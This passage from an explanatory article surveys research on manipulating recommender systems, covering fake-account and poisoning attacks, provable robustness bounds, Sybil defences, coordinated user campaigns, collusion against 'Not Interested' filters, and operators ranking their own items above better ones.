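| 5 | 31% | 2.3 |
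| 10 | 9.5% | 9.6 |
| 11 | 7.5% | 12.4 |

In the best case for the defence, every clean model votes for the same film. To push that film off the list, the attacker must get more votes for each of ten other films, which takes more than ten times as many poisoned models as clean ones. Eleven fake accounts are enough to do this, so at these settings no certificate can cover more than ten fake accounts. On the larger MovieLens dataset, with samples of 500 from 6,040 users, the same calculation gives a maximum of 27. Clean models usually disagree somewhat, which lowers these limits.

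Ten accounts in 943 is about 1%, far more than the 0.1% in the detection example. But the maximum depends on the share of users in each sample, not on the platform's size. If each sample contained 21% of a million users, the maximum would still be about ten fake accounts. Michael Smith's streaming operation had 1,040 accounts, and the second network that TikTok found in Romania had more than 27,000.

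Training each model on a smaller sample of users raises the number of fake accounts the guarantee can cover, but gives each model less to learn from. To cover 1,000 fakes among a million users, each model could train on at most about 2,400 people. Each user would then appear in roughly 240 of the 100,000 models, leaving few votes for building their recommendation list. Jia and colleagues suggest that limiting how many items a fake account can rate would allow stronger guarantees, since an operator can easily notice an account that rates an entire catalogue. Whether any learning rule could do much better is a theoretical question.

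Honest users lost little accuracy in the tests. With an item-based method, 33.3% of PORE's recommendations on the smaller dataset were films the user had rated in the hidden test data, compared with 33.1% for a single model trained on everyone. On the larger dataset, the figures were 26.3% and 27.0%. These runs used samples of 300 and 1,000 users, for which the maximum falls to 6 and 13 fake accounts, but accuracy was similar with other sample sizes. The main drawback is having to train so many models, though the researchers reduced the number to 1,000 for a dataset of ten million ratings.

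PORE's certificate guarantees that a certain number of good recommendations stay on a user's list, but it does not cover the most common aim of an attack, which is to promote a particular item. If nine out of ten recommendations are certain to stay, an attacker can still put the same product in the tenth place on every user's list, for an HR@10 of 100%. Protection against promotion would require a guaranteed upper limit on how many users see that product, which Jia and colleagues left for future work.

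The calculation also requires the original ratings to be free of fakes. If an operator ran it on data that already contained fakes, the certificate would guard only against additional fake accounts, and it would also protect any influence the existing fakes had gained.

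## How far can the effect of manipulation be limited in theory?

At the tested settings, PORE's certificate holds against any attacker who controls at most a few dozen accounts. Other theorists have proved limits that still hold when manipulators supply 10% or even half of the data. But these limits cover total or average harm rather than harm to a particular item, and most require users to keep reporting what they thought of the items they tried.

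### A bound on average distortion

*Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, by Xiang Yan and Benjamin Van Roy, studies recommenders that predict ratings as probabilities, such as an 80% chance that a user will like a product. Manipulators supply a share r of the profiles in the training data. A new, honest user then rates products one at a time, and the recommender predicts each rating from her earlier ones.

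Distortion measures how far the fake profiles shift those predictions. Let p be the prediction for a product that the recommender would make from honest profiles alone, and q the prediction it makes from all profiles. Then:

distortion = average of D(p, q) over the first n products

where D(p, q) = Σ p(x) × ln[p(x) / q(x)], summed over the possible ratings x

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when the two are identical. If fake profiles lower a predicted 80% chance of a "like" to 60%, D is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.09.

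The result applies to what Yan and Van Roy call linear algorithms. Such an algorithm learns a model that gives a probability to every possible complete set of ratings, and combining two groups of profiles simply averages their models:

model from all profiles = (1 − r) × model from honest profiles + r × model from fake profiles

For every algorithm of this kind, they proved that:

distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r))

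The proof relies on the fact that the fake part of the model can add probability to a set of ratings but can't remove any, so each set keeps at least 1 − r times its honest probability. The divergence between the honest model and the combined one is therefore at most ln(1/(1 − r)). When a user rates the whole catalogue, that divergence equals the sum of the divergences of the separate predictions, so an attacker can cause a total distortion of at most 0.105 for an average user when r is 10%. The limit on the average distortion per prediction falls as she rates more products. The bound holds even if the manipulators coordinate and know the algorithm and every honest rating.

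The user's own ratings gradually limit the harm from fake data. Suppose r is 10%, so the honest part of the model starts with nine times the weight of the fake part. If the honest part assigns a probability of 0.8 to each rating she makes and the fake part assigns 0.4, each rating doubles the odds in favour of the honest part, from 9:1 to 18:1 after one rating and 288:1 after five. The algorithm does not need to identify the fake profiles, because the ones that predict her ratings badly lose weight and the rest do little harm.

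### From distortion to accuracy

Yan and Van Roy also translate distortion into lost accuracy for a recommender that predicts only "like" or "dislike". The share of correct predictions falls by at most √(distortion / 2), so with the bound above:

drop in accuracy ≤ √[ ln(1/(1 − r)) / (2n) ]

For r = 10% and n = 21, this is √(0.105/42), or 0.05. A recommender that would be right 80% of the time without manipulation is still right about 75% of the time with it. The table gives the approximate number of ratings for other cases.

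| Fake share of profiles | Ratings for a drop of at most 5 points | Ratings for a drop of at most 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 50 |
| 10% | 21 | 527 |
| 50% | 139 | 3,466 |

Yan and Van Roy suggest that an operator could require 21 ratings from new users before recommending anything, but many people would never rate that many products. The average reader in the Amazon Books data used to test *IndirectAD* had about 8 recorded interactions. At that number, the bound allows a drop of 8 points when 10% of profiles are fake. The bound also applies to an average over many predictions, so it does not guarantee anything about the prediction for a single product, such as the 22nd.

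### Why nearest-neighbour methods escape the bound

A nearest-neighbour recommender does not average models in this way, and Yan and Van Roy constructed a case in which its errors never shrink. All honest users agree that odd-numbered products are good and even-numbered ones bad. The products come in pairs, and each honest user has left some pairs unrated. For every honest profile, the attacker adds a copy with the missing ratings filled in wrongly. The recommender takes the profiles that rate the next product, finds those that best match the user's ratings so far, and predicts the user's rating from them.

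At the start of every pair, a third of the best matches are honest profiles, a third are copies that give the right answer, and a third are copies that give the wrong one. The prediction for a good product is therefore 2/3 instead of 1. Once the user has rated the pair, the copies that were wrong about it match her less well and drop out, but copies whose first wrong answer is in the next pair replace them. The typical (root-mean-square) error stays at 0.24 however many products she rates. When half of the profiles are fake, as they are here, the bound for a linear algorithm is below 0.24 after seven ratings and keeps falling. A cleverer nearest-neighbour method might handle this case, but Yan and Van Roy note that it would be hard to know whether it handled all others.

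They then compared three methods on 200,000 Netflix ratings of 500 films by 5,000 users. They trained on 4,000 of the users and added fake profiles until these made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total. The fake profiles gave half the films the top rating and imitated ordinary ratings for the rest.

- Kernel density estimation, a linear algorithm, keeps every profile and weights it by how well it matches the user so far. A disagreement of one star cuts a profile's weight to roughly a fifth.
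- Naive Bayes sorts profiles into types. Under certain assumptions about the data, it behaves more and more like a linear algorithm as the data grows.
- The nearest-neighbour method used the ten most similar profiles.

Distortion fell for all three methods as the number of films a user had rated rose to 40. For users with long histories, distortion was much lower with the first two methods and stayed below the theoretical bound, while with the nearest-neighbour method it far exceeded the bound. The two more robust methods were also more accurate for these users, with naive Bayes making the smallest errors and the nearest-neighbour method the largest. None of the methods was competitive with Netflix's own system, but Yan and Van Roy had not tuned them to be. The fakes followed a standard template, so the test does not show how close a purpose-built attack could come to the bound.

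### A seller cares about one product

The main gap in the guarantee is that it limits only the average effect across products, while a seller usually wants to change the results for one product. Yan and Van Roy acknowledge this, but they chose an average because an operator does not know how many manipulators there are or what they want.

The gap matters because fake profiles can copy honest ones exactly except for one film, which every fake profile lists as liked. The user's other ratings then provide no evidence for reducing the fake profiles' weight. If 10% of profiles are fake and honest data gives a 5% chance that she will like the film, the combined prediction is 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. This single prediction uses nearly half of the available distortion (0.047 out of 0.105), but the effect is tiny when averaged over a long history.

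With 0.1% fake profiles, the same attack raises the prediction only from 5% to 5.1%. But the bound is also an average over users, and an attacker can target a few. If the fakes all imitate a taste that one genuine user in a thousand shares, there are about as many fakes as genuine users with that taste. Once a user's ratings show that she shares it, about half of the weight behind her predictions comes from fakes, and the predicted chance that she will like the film rises above 50%. *IndirectAD* also worked best on a cluster of similar readers.

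### Influence that accounts have to earn

Yan and Van Roy's bound weakens as the share of fake profiles approaches 100%. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe the influence limiter, a method that needs no assumption about the share of honest raters. It gives new accounts almost no influence and lets them earn more by being useful.

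The limiter works separately for each person who receives recommendations, such as Ana, and uses the order in which ratings arrive.

1. Another account rates a film, which changes the prediction for Ana.
2. Ana later rates the film herself, so the system can calculate whether that change made the prediction better or worse.
3. The account's balance goes up or down by the size of the improvement or harm.
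4. On the next film, the system shrinks the account's effect so that the harm it could do is no greater than its balance.

Each account starts with a balance of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand and c is the total damage it will tolerate. If c is 1 and n is 100, an account starts with 0.01. If its honest ratings then reduce Ana's prediction errors by 0.05, its balance grows to 0.06. It can now do 0.06 of harm, but after subtracting the 0.05 it has already contributed, the net damage is at most 0.01. A hundred such accounts can do at most 1 unit of net damage, whatever they rate. Someone who wants as much influence as possible should therefore rate honestly.

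A seller can still promote a film by having accounts help Ana choose ordinary films for months, then use their entire balance on the seller's own film. Ana's total loss is small because the earlier advice was good, but the seller has succeeded. Resnick and Sami say explicitly that they limit net damage rather than prevent damage to any single item.

The limiter also discards much of the information that honest newcomers contribute. Resnick and Sami proved that the total information discarded from each honest rater, across all the items they rate, grows in proportion to log(n/c). With c fixed at 1, preparing for 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 doubles this loss. The loss matters little for someone who rates thousands of items, but it could be most of the contribution of someone who rates eight.

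A better design can't avoid this loss of information. Until a rater has supplied many ratings, a recommender can't reliably distinguish a knowledgeable person from someone guessing at random, so it has to limit the influence of both. Resnick and Sami proved that, in the worst case, every system with the same protection must discard an amount of information that grows at the same logarithmic rate. A system that could withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts would have to ignore honest raters completely.

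Resnick and Sami's guarantee covers only the immediate effect of a rating on a prediction. A rating can also distort the underlying algorithm's predictions for later items, and an attacker who knows the algorithm can calculate how. They left protection against this for future work.

A later theorem shows that honest users need not be a majority. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, considers users who repeatedly decide whether to accept a suggested item. His method guarantees that any group of honest users does almost as well as if they had known from the start which items were worth accepting. If a share α of users is honest and each user makes k decisions, the shortfall per decision for an honest user is at most proportional to:

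1 / (α × k^(1/3))

This limit doubles if the honest share is halved, and halving the limit takes eight times as many decisions. The method only accepts or rejects suggestions, so they have to come from another source. Christiano points out that the method is poorly suited to cases where hundreds of merchants offer the same product and a buyer wants the best one.

### Why majorities fail when accounts are free

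These guarantees weaken as fake accounts multiply, so their value depends on how difficult or expensive it is to create an account. The standard analysis comes from peer-to-peer networks, in which computers know one another only through messages. Designers of such networks often seek Byzantine resilience, meaning bounded error even when a minority of participants behave arbitrarily. That protection fails if one machine can pose as a majority of the participants. Douceur called this a Sybil attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002).

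Douceur examined how a network without a central authority could check that two identities belong to different machines. One way is to make each identity complete a resource-intensive task, such as solving a computational puzzle. An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can then pass as 50 participants. If the identities are tested at different times, even one ordinary machine can pass repeatedly under new names.

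Existing members can also vouch for new ones. But if approval from five members is enough, an attacker who gets five identities accepted can use them to admit any number of others. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic conditions, such as everyone having nearly equal resources and all the tests happening at once.

The operator of an online platform can act as a central authority by demanding a payment card or a passport. Yan and Van Roy object that on a service such as YouTube this would intrude on privacy and drive users away. An operator that skips such checks can't assume most of its accounts belong to different people.

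Recommenders also need much more than an honest majority of accounts. Yu, Shi and colleagues point out in *DSybil* (2009) that typically only 0.1% to 1% of honest users vote on any one item. An attacker with 100,000 hijacked computers and one account on each could outvote those users on a service with 10 million honest users, and perhaps on one with 100 million.

### Limiting damage from billions of fake votes

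DSybil, the method in that paper, uses trust scores instead of simply counting votes. It suits services such as Digg, a news site where users voted for stories they liked. Like the influence limiter, it keeps separate records for each person it serves. In Ana's records, each account has a trust score that starts at zero.

1. If the combined trust of a story's voters reaches a threshold, DSybil recommends that story. If no story reaches the threshold, it recommends one at random.
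2. If Ana reports that the story was bad, DSybil halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.
3. If a randomly chosen story was good, voters with no trust share a small fixed amount, and then DSybil doubles the trust of all the story's voters.
4. If a story above the threshold was good, nobody gains any trust.

The last rule prevents fake accounts from earning trust by voting for stories that Ana would have seen anyway. It also deprives some honest voters of trust, but Yu and colleagues show that removing it would allow much more damage, because the number of bad recommendations could then grow in direct proportion to the number of fake accounts.

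With the rule in place, the expected number of bad stories Ana reads is at most proportional to:

D × log M

M is the largest number of fake accounts that vote on any one story. D is the number of like-minded users whose votes together cover a good share of the stories Ana would like. Each of these users needs only a limited number of doublings to reach the threshold alone. In the Digg data, the limit is 18 doublings if 10,000 fake accounts vote on a story, and 36 if 10 billion do. Yu and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this rate of growth under their assumptions.

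The guarantee is useful only if D is small. D was small on Digg because a few people voted on a very large number of stories. Even if only one user in a hundred shared Ana's taste, fewer than five of those users were enough to cover 60% of the stories. If everyone had voted equally often, covering the same share would have taken at least 240 of them.

Yu and colleagues calculated the worst case by assuming that Ana reads 20 stories a day from a pool of 100 good and 100 bad ones. With 10 billion fake votes per story, against about 1,239 from honest users, at most about 12% of the stories she reads would be bad, compared with 50% if they were chosen at random. The limit falls to about 6% if she has used the system for a day before the attack starts, and to about 4% after a month. The example attacks that the researchers ran did less damage than these limits allow.

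DSybil is consistent with Resnick and Sami's impossibility result because, although it tolerates an unlimited number of fake accounts over time, its guarantee depends on a limit to how many vote on one story. Yu and colleagues propose to enforce a loose limit with weekly computational puzzles, and estimate that 10 billion votes on a story would require about a million hijacked computers. DSybil also relies on Ana reporting honestly on what she reads, and it can't yet handle five-star ratings. An attacker could still build up trust with many readers and then use it to show them all the same bad story once.

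### When a large model gives attackers more room

Recommenders that train one shared set of parameters on everyone's data do not keep separate trust records for each person. Hoang (2024) proved in *The poison of dimensionality* that such training can fail completely when a model has too many parameters, even with strong defences.

At each training step, every data point pulls the model's parameters in the direction that would reduce the error on that point, and ordinary training averages these pulls. Because of this averaging, an attacker can give a linear model any parameters they like with a single poisoned point, provided the point can be extreme enough. Robust training replaces the average with a rule that limits how strongly one point can pull. Hoang studied two such rules. The clipped mean shortens any pull above a set length before averaging, and the geometric median chooses the value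 with the smallest total distance to all the pulls.

These rules control each step, but not necessarily where training ends up. Let D now be the number of parameters, H the number of honest data points and P the number of poisoned ones. Hoang proved that an attacker can choose any target model and create poisoned points that make training stop there if:

D ≥ 169 × (H/P)²

If about 1% of the points are poisoned, or one for every 100 honest points, the threshold is 169 × 10,000, about 1.7 million parameters. If 0.1% are poisoned, it is about 169 million.

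In a model with many parameters, honest data points pull in almost unrelated directions, so most of their pulls cancel out. If the maximum pull of any point is 1, each honest point adds at most about 13/√D to the combined pull, while a poisoned point can pull the opposite way with a strength of 1. When D is 1.69 million, each honest point adds at most about 0.01, so one poisoned point can cancel the contributions of about a hundred honest ones. In linear regression, the poisoned points can even have ordinary-looking inputs, with only their labels chosen to fit the attacker's model.

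The theorem has limits that the formula doesn't show. Its proof also requires H to be at least 6,272 × D × ln D, which is about 150 billion honest data points for a model with 1.69 million parameters. A variant in the same paper needs about half as many. The proof shows that training stays at the attacker's model if it gets there, but not that it always gets there.

Hoang's experiments suggest that poisoning can do harm in models far smaller than the formula's threshold. Two poisoned points among 5,002 seriously harmed a linear regression model trained with another robust rule, the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values. For that ratio, the formula gives a threshold of about a billion parameters, but the largest model tested had 5,000. As Hoang added parameters, errors first fell and then rose, and the model size that worked best was smaller when there was more poison. Tests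 with pictures of digits and clothes showed the same pattern. The simulated attacker controlled the pulls directly, which is easier than finding real data points that produce them.

Hoang lists content recommendation among the uses at risk and suggests that models trained on such contested data should have no more than billions of parameters. But the theorem covers only linear and logistic regression, and it assumes that honest inputs are spread evenly in all directions and that an attacker can choose any input. For neural networks, Hoang offers only an informal argument and expects the threshold to be higher.

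A recommender that learns vectors also breaks these assumptions. Such a recommender for the Amazon Books data, with 64 numbers per vector, would have about 2.7 million parameters, more than the 1.7 million threshold. However, each click mainly affects one user's vector and one item's vector, so honest clicks on the same book change the same few numbers instead of pulling the model in unrelated directions. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether this recommender is safe.

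### Why the results don't contradict each other

"Linear" means different things in the two bodies of work. In Yan and Van Roy's linear algorithms, fake profiles add a separate part to the model and leave the part built from honest profiles unchanged. Yan and Van Roy proved that every such algorithm is a form of kernel density estimation, which keeps each profile's contribution separate. In Hoang's linear models, all data points adjust the same parameters, so poisoned data can overwrite what the model learned from honest data.

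They also differ in what the system can take as true.

| Result | Limit on the attacker | What stays bounded | Information the system can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Van Roy | Share of profiles | Average shift in predictions | The user's own ratings |
| Influence limiter (Resnick and Sami) | Number of accounts | Net added error for one user | The user's own later ratings |
| DSybil (Yu and colleagues) | Fake votes per item | Bad items one user tries | The user's own reports |
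| Hoang | Number of poisoned points | Nothing, above the threshold | None |

Ana has no reason to deceive a system about her own taste, so a recommender that serves her can test everyone else's data against what she reports. Hoang's training rule has no such reference, because it must treat all data points alike and produce one model for everybody. Personal checks protect new users least, since a person with two ratings has given the system almost nothing to check against. Hoang's setting leaves out this weakness.

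As a partial remedy, Hoang suggests combining all the data from each source before applying the robust rule. An attacker with one account then gains nothing by adding more clicks, and honest sources pull the model in more useful directions. If each honest source supplies 100 data points, the danger threshold might rise about a hundredfold, though Hoang could not prove this. With this remedy, security again depends on the share of fake accounts, and differences in taste between honest people would make the attacker's task easier.

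## When users coordinate, is it an attack or a legitimate demand?

The theorems on manipulation include the number of people who supply misleading data, but not their identities or motives. The same formulas therefore apply to a thousand fans who agree to praise a song they have barely heard and to a promoter with a thousand fake accounts.

Real campaigns differ in purpose. De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, mention delivery workers who jointly declined low-paying orders to raise their pay, players who left waves of bad reviews on the games shop Steam to protest its policies, and companies that sell fake grassroots support. *Sync or Sink* (2025) cites a press report about Taylor Swift fans who shared tips for making an old album disappear when she released her own re-recording. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Influence Algorithms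 Together*, followed 43 organisers for two years as they mobilised millions of fans to influence algorithms.

Algorithmic collective action is coordinated behaviour by users that aims to steer a machine learning model towards a shared goal, a formal definition that *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) credits to Hardt and colleagues. In the version set out in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), members agree on a rule for editing their own data. The platform then trains on one dataset that mixes edited and unedited records and contains nothing to show why anyone made an edit.

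### Fans who add one song

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) applied the idea to recommenders. In its hypothetical scenario, fans of a little-known artist each add the same new song to a playlist they already own. They change nothing else, so their playlists remain pleasant to listen to. The fans decide only where to put the song.

In one strategy, group members place the promoted song directly after the rarest song in each playlist. Nearly half of the songs in the data occur only once, so a single placement can supply most of the evidence about what should follow such a song. In the other, they place it before a song popular within the group, which concentrates their effort on similar listening situations.

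The researchers took a model that the streaming service Deezer had used for all its customers and trained it on a million Spotify playlists. They measured amplification, the share of other people's playlists for which the model recommends the song divided by the share of playlists the fans changed. An amplification of 1 means the fans' influence is proportional to the size of their group.

| Playlists changed (approximate) | Amplification, random position | Amplification, after the rarest song | Other playlists that get the song, after the rarest song |
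|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 22.8 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 2,000 | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

Amplification reached 25 at best, about 40 times that of an ordinary song that was equally common in the training data. The fans need to know which songs are rare, but public play counts are a good substitute for the platform's own data. Using counts collected in 2024, a group with 1% of the playlists achieved over 85% of the possible gain, even though the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017.

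Other listeners lost little. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the song's new recommendations displaced one the listener would have wanted. The losses were spread across artists at all levels of popularity. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner contrast this with fake-profile attacks, but they also warn that a star, or one person with many playlists, could use the same method. The model would learn the same thing from 200 playlists whether they belonged to many fans or to one promoter.

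### Readers who promote books they don't want

Fans in the playlist study promote something they like, while *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) studies people who promote something to benefit others. For example, some readers on TikTok deliberately engage with books by marginalised authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses them. In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 said they had tried to influence what other people see.

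Their model recommender compresses the ratings table into its main patterns and discards any pattern whose strength, or singular value, is below a threshold. Suppose 100 readers rate a bestseller 5 and a niche novel 0, while four others do the reverse. These two patterns have strengths of 50 and 10. If the threshold is 15, the system discards the second pattern and recommends the bestseller to everyone. If 50 of the bestseller's fans then rate the novel 4 instead of 0, the weaker pattern's strength rises to about 20, so the system keeps it. It now recommends the novel to the four readers who like it, and still recommends the bestseller to those 50 fans because they rated it higher.

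Adding participants can make the campaign less effective. If all 100 joined in, ratings for the two books would rise together, and the weaker pattern's strength would fall to about 8. Fedorova and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such a campaign improves recommendations for some users without worsening them for anyone. Even if participants see the campaign as a protest, the platform may benefit too, because its recommendations become more accurate and people interact more.

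They also ran a simulation with data from Goodreads, a site where readers keep lists of books. The recommender, a small language model, picked two books out of four. Before the campaign, it picked books by ten niche authors for 7% to 58% of the readers who wanted them. Afterwards, it did so for 90% to 100%, and overall accuracy fell by at most 0.2%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The campaign involved 80% of the readers of popular books, and only 10 to 26 test readers wanted each niche author. Most test questions probably included none of the promoted books, so the accuracy figure is a poor measure of how often the system would recommend those books to people who did not want them.

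### Two groups at once

Platforms rarely face one campaign at a time. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) found that a second group could cut the first group's success by as much as 75%. They studied a program that sorts résumés by occupation. Each group inserted its own unusual character into its members' résumés so that the program would learn to link the character with a chosen job. Each group succeeded almost every time when it acted alone, but their success could fall to nearly 25% when both acted, because the software that prepares the text treated the two characters as identical, which neither group could easily have foreseen.

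The same researchers tested a recommender with film ratings. Groups of 10, 20 or 50 users gave ten films the highest or lowest rating. Two groups helped each other if both promoted films or both demoted them. A promoting group and a demoting group hindered each other, even though the researchers had chosen groups with tastes as different as possible. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members were. A recommender that responds to campaigns therefore favours large groups, whatever the merits of their demands.

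### A guarantee based on "Not Interested" clicks

These campaigns worked through ratings and playlists. A "Not Interested" button gives users a more direct way to object, and De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, turned it into a guarantee. Their method limits the average share of recommendations that users flag as unwanted. It gives every video a safety score for each user and removes those that score below a threshold λ. To set λ, the platform uses past data from n users, the calibration set, and chooses the smallest value for which:

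n/(n + 1) × (average flagged share at λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the promised limit. This technique, conformal risk control, works with any recommender, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the next user and the n earlier ones is equally likely. The next user's expected flagging rate then equals the average for all n + 1 people. The term 1/(n + 1) allows for the worst case, in which she flags everything. The guarantee holds on average across users, not for each individual.

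The method fills gaps in the list with videos the user has already seen and not flagged. This almost broke the guarantee, because some people flagged a video only on the second viewing, so their behaviour no longer matched the calibration data. Limiting the replacements to videos the person had watched the first time, rather than skipped at once, solved the problem.

The researchers tested the method on data from Kuaishou, the Chinese video platform. Even among users who had given negative feedback at least once, 60% flagged fewer than one video in a thousand. The few who flagged many had a disproportionate influence on the shared threshold, which made the filter stricter than most users needed.

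### How 1% of users can tighten everyone's filter

In their 2026 paper, De Toni and colleagues asked what happens if a group exploits this deliberately. Suppose K of the Q calibration users collude and flag an average share r of the videos that remain on their lists. The limit for honest users becomes:

honest users' expected flagged share ≤ α − r × K/(Q + 1)

or zero, if the right-hand side is negative. The original promise still holds, but the filter becomes stricter than anyone asked for. For example, suppose honest users flag 0.2% of recommendations and the platform promises to cut this by a quarter, to 0.15%. If 1% of users collude and each flags 10% of their list, they use up 0.1 percentage points. That leaves 0.05% for everyone else, so the filter has to cut unwanted videos by three quarters.

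Colluders who want a looser filter have much less power. If 1% of the calibration users never flag anything, the share of content that honest users flag can exceed the promised limit by only about 1% of that limit.

The researchers simulated groups of up to 1% of the Kuaishou users, about 40 people, who flagged between 0.1% and 10% of the videos they saw. The most harmful strategy was to flag the videos that the system rated safest. The filter removes risky videos first, so the ones rated safest stay on the list until the threshold is very strict. The other strategies were to flag the most-liked videos, the highest-ranked ones, everything in one category, or videos at random.

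In the worst case, 40 people who flagged 1% of what they saw reduced nDCG for other users by 20%. The paper's formula subtracts one nDCG score from the other, so 20% seems to mean a drop of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the relative loss would be larger. When 0.2% of users colluded and each flagged 10% of videos, nDCG fell by about 10% if they chose the safest videos and 2% if they chose the most-liked ones. Recommendations became worse because the filter replaced new videos with ones the person had already seen, which could make up as much as 80% of a list under the most harmful strategy.

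The 20% figure depends on the group knowing the platform's hidden safety scores. De Toni and colleagues consider this unrealistic in most cases, although an organised group might estimate the scores. Without the scores, the group had to flag far more videos to have much effect.

The group could not suppress a chosen category. Flagging every video in that category reduced its exposure no more than flagging the same number of random videos, because the threshold depends on the number of flags, not on which videos were flagged. But the researchers recalculated the threshold without retraining the model that produces the safety scores. If a live platform retrained this model on the flags, the model might learn to treat the whole category as unwanted.

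Their remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each person from that person's own history, so a group's flags affect only its members. Against the most harmful strategy, the change raised nDCG by up to 0.3 and nearly eliminated the repeated videos. But the method needs a lot of data. With a limit of 0.15%, the formula cannot be satisfied until a user has at least 666 recorded interactions, even if she has flagged nothing. The median user in the Kuaishou data watched 4,623 videos in a month, but new users would need a default setting. Tastes also have to stay stable, or a person's past is no longer exchangeable with her future.

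### Where could the line go?

This attack doesn't require fake or even malicious users. De Toni and colleagues point out that a small group of people who sincerely flag many videos could have the same effect. Some may press "Not Interested" because they are tired of repeats, and the filter would then show them more repeats.

A rule that allowed coordination by real people and banned fake accounts would protect the playlist fans, but also paid crowds. De Toni and colleagues cite a price of $0.80 to $3 for engagement from 100 real users. The rule would also be hard to enforce. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that researchers can detect coordination quite well but have had limited success in telling authentic groups from inauthentic ones, or harmless groups from harmful ones. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*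 (2026) reports that in one dataset, 1,140 coordinated bots and 1,140 people showed similar patterns of change in their actions.

European law also leaves this question open. The Digital Services Act, as quoted in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, requires very large platforms to assess risks from "intentional manipulation of their service, including by inauthentic use or automated exploitation". The word "including" means that manipulation could also cover real people acting by hand.

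Openness helps somewhat in telling a legitimate demand from an attack. If a campaign announces its aims, other users can dispute them and the operator can take them into account. But harassment campaigns also recruit in public, and workers who fear retaliation have good reasons to organise in private.

Consent distinguishes attacks from legitimate demands less well than it first appears to. The fans agree to change their own playlists. The listeners who then hear the song have not agreed to it, but the same is true of almost everything else a recommender shows them.

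Harm to third parties is the most useful of these tests because an operator can estimate it without guessing at motives. The operator can retrain the model without the group's data and compare the recommendations everyone else receives. By this measure, the simulated playlist campaign looks mild and the worst flagging campaign looks serious. A weakness of the test is that the operator both measures the harm and decides which losses count. A boycott that costs the platform money but leaves other users' recommendations intact should pass, but the operator has little reason to judge it legitimate.

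### Whose security?

This conflict of interest is central to the case against suppressing coordination. Karan and colleagues object that the usual terms "attackers" and "defenders" assume the system is good for everyone and worth defending. *Adversarial for Good?* (2021) examined the impact statements in papers on attacks and defences at a major machine learning conference, and found that most treated greater security as a benefit regardless of what the system was for. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) uses facial recognition to show that making a system harder to fool can harm people who have good reason to resist it and little say in its use.

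One user's data has almost no effect on a large recommender, so users who can't act together have little influence except by leaving. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) argues that harms such as discrimination fall on groups, and that groups need ways to pool their resources and challenge these harms. The platform can also affect whether users coordinate. In the model in *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026), a platform increases collective action by making the users most inclined to act visible to everyone, and reduces it by making the least inclined visible instead.

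Most users belong to no campaign, and they also have a claim to protection. A group's influence depends on its size, its organisation and how well its tactics suit the algorithm. Li and colleagues likewise conclude from their simulations that coordination works when its timing or structure matches what the ranking rewards. None of these factors makes a group's demand fair. If 40 people can fill thousands of other users' lists with old videos, preventing this serves those users as well as the platform.

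Separate thresholds give that protection without anyone having to judge motives, but they also prevent a group that sincerely wants stricter filtering for everyone from imposing it. The playlist case has no equivalent remedy, because users there coordinate in order to change what strangers hear. A cap that stops a promoter with 200 playlists will also stop 200 fans, unless the operator can tell that the fans are 200 different people.

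## How can a platform turn its recommender against its users?

A platform's operator can limit how much users influence one another's recommendations, and it has far more influence over those recommendations than any user does. It writes the ranking formula, can change it at any time and keeps the logs, so it doesn't need fake accounts or planted text. Threat models for outsiders limit the attacker to a certain number of fake accounts or planted words, but no such limit applies to the operator.

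### Intent, indifference and error

An online shop might rank its own batteries above better ones through intent, indifference or error, and customers would see the same page in each case. If it is intent, a manager may have ordered the ranking to raise profits, knowing that customers would get worse batteries. If it is indifference, the shop may have trained its ranking model to maximise revenue without ever checking how this affected customers. If it is an error, an engineer may have loaded the wrong sales figures.

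The cause of the harm affects what would fix it. An operator that made an error usually wants to hear about it. An indifferent operator may change course if somebody measures the harm and imposes consequences for it. An operator that acts on purpose has a reason to hide what it is doing. Indifference can also become intent if an operator learns of the harm and chooses to leave the formula unchanged.

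### A hidden weight in the ranking

The simplest way to work against users is to favour items that earn the operator more money. A ranking formula that does this could be:

score = user value + w × platform gain

User value is the operator's estimate of how good an item is for the user. Platform gain is what the operator earns by showing the item, such as the profit on an own-brand product or an advertiser's fee. The weight w sets how much that gain counts.

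| | User value | Platform gain | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 0.25 | Score if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.825 | 0.85 |
| Item B | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.825 | 0.95 |

Item B overtakes item A once w exceeds 0.25, the difference in user value (0.10) divided by the difference in gain (0.4). The user then gets an item worth 0.10 less to her, and the operator earns 0.4 more. A smaller w would not reorder this pair but could still swap items with nearly equal user value. If their user values differed by only 0.01 and their gains still differed by 0.4, a w just over 0.025 would be enough, though the user would lose very little.

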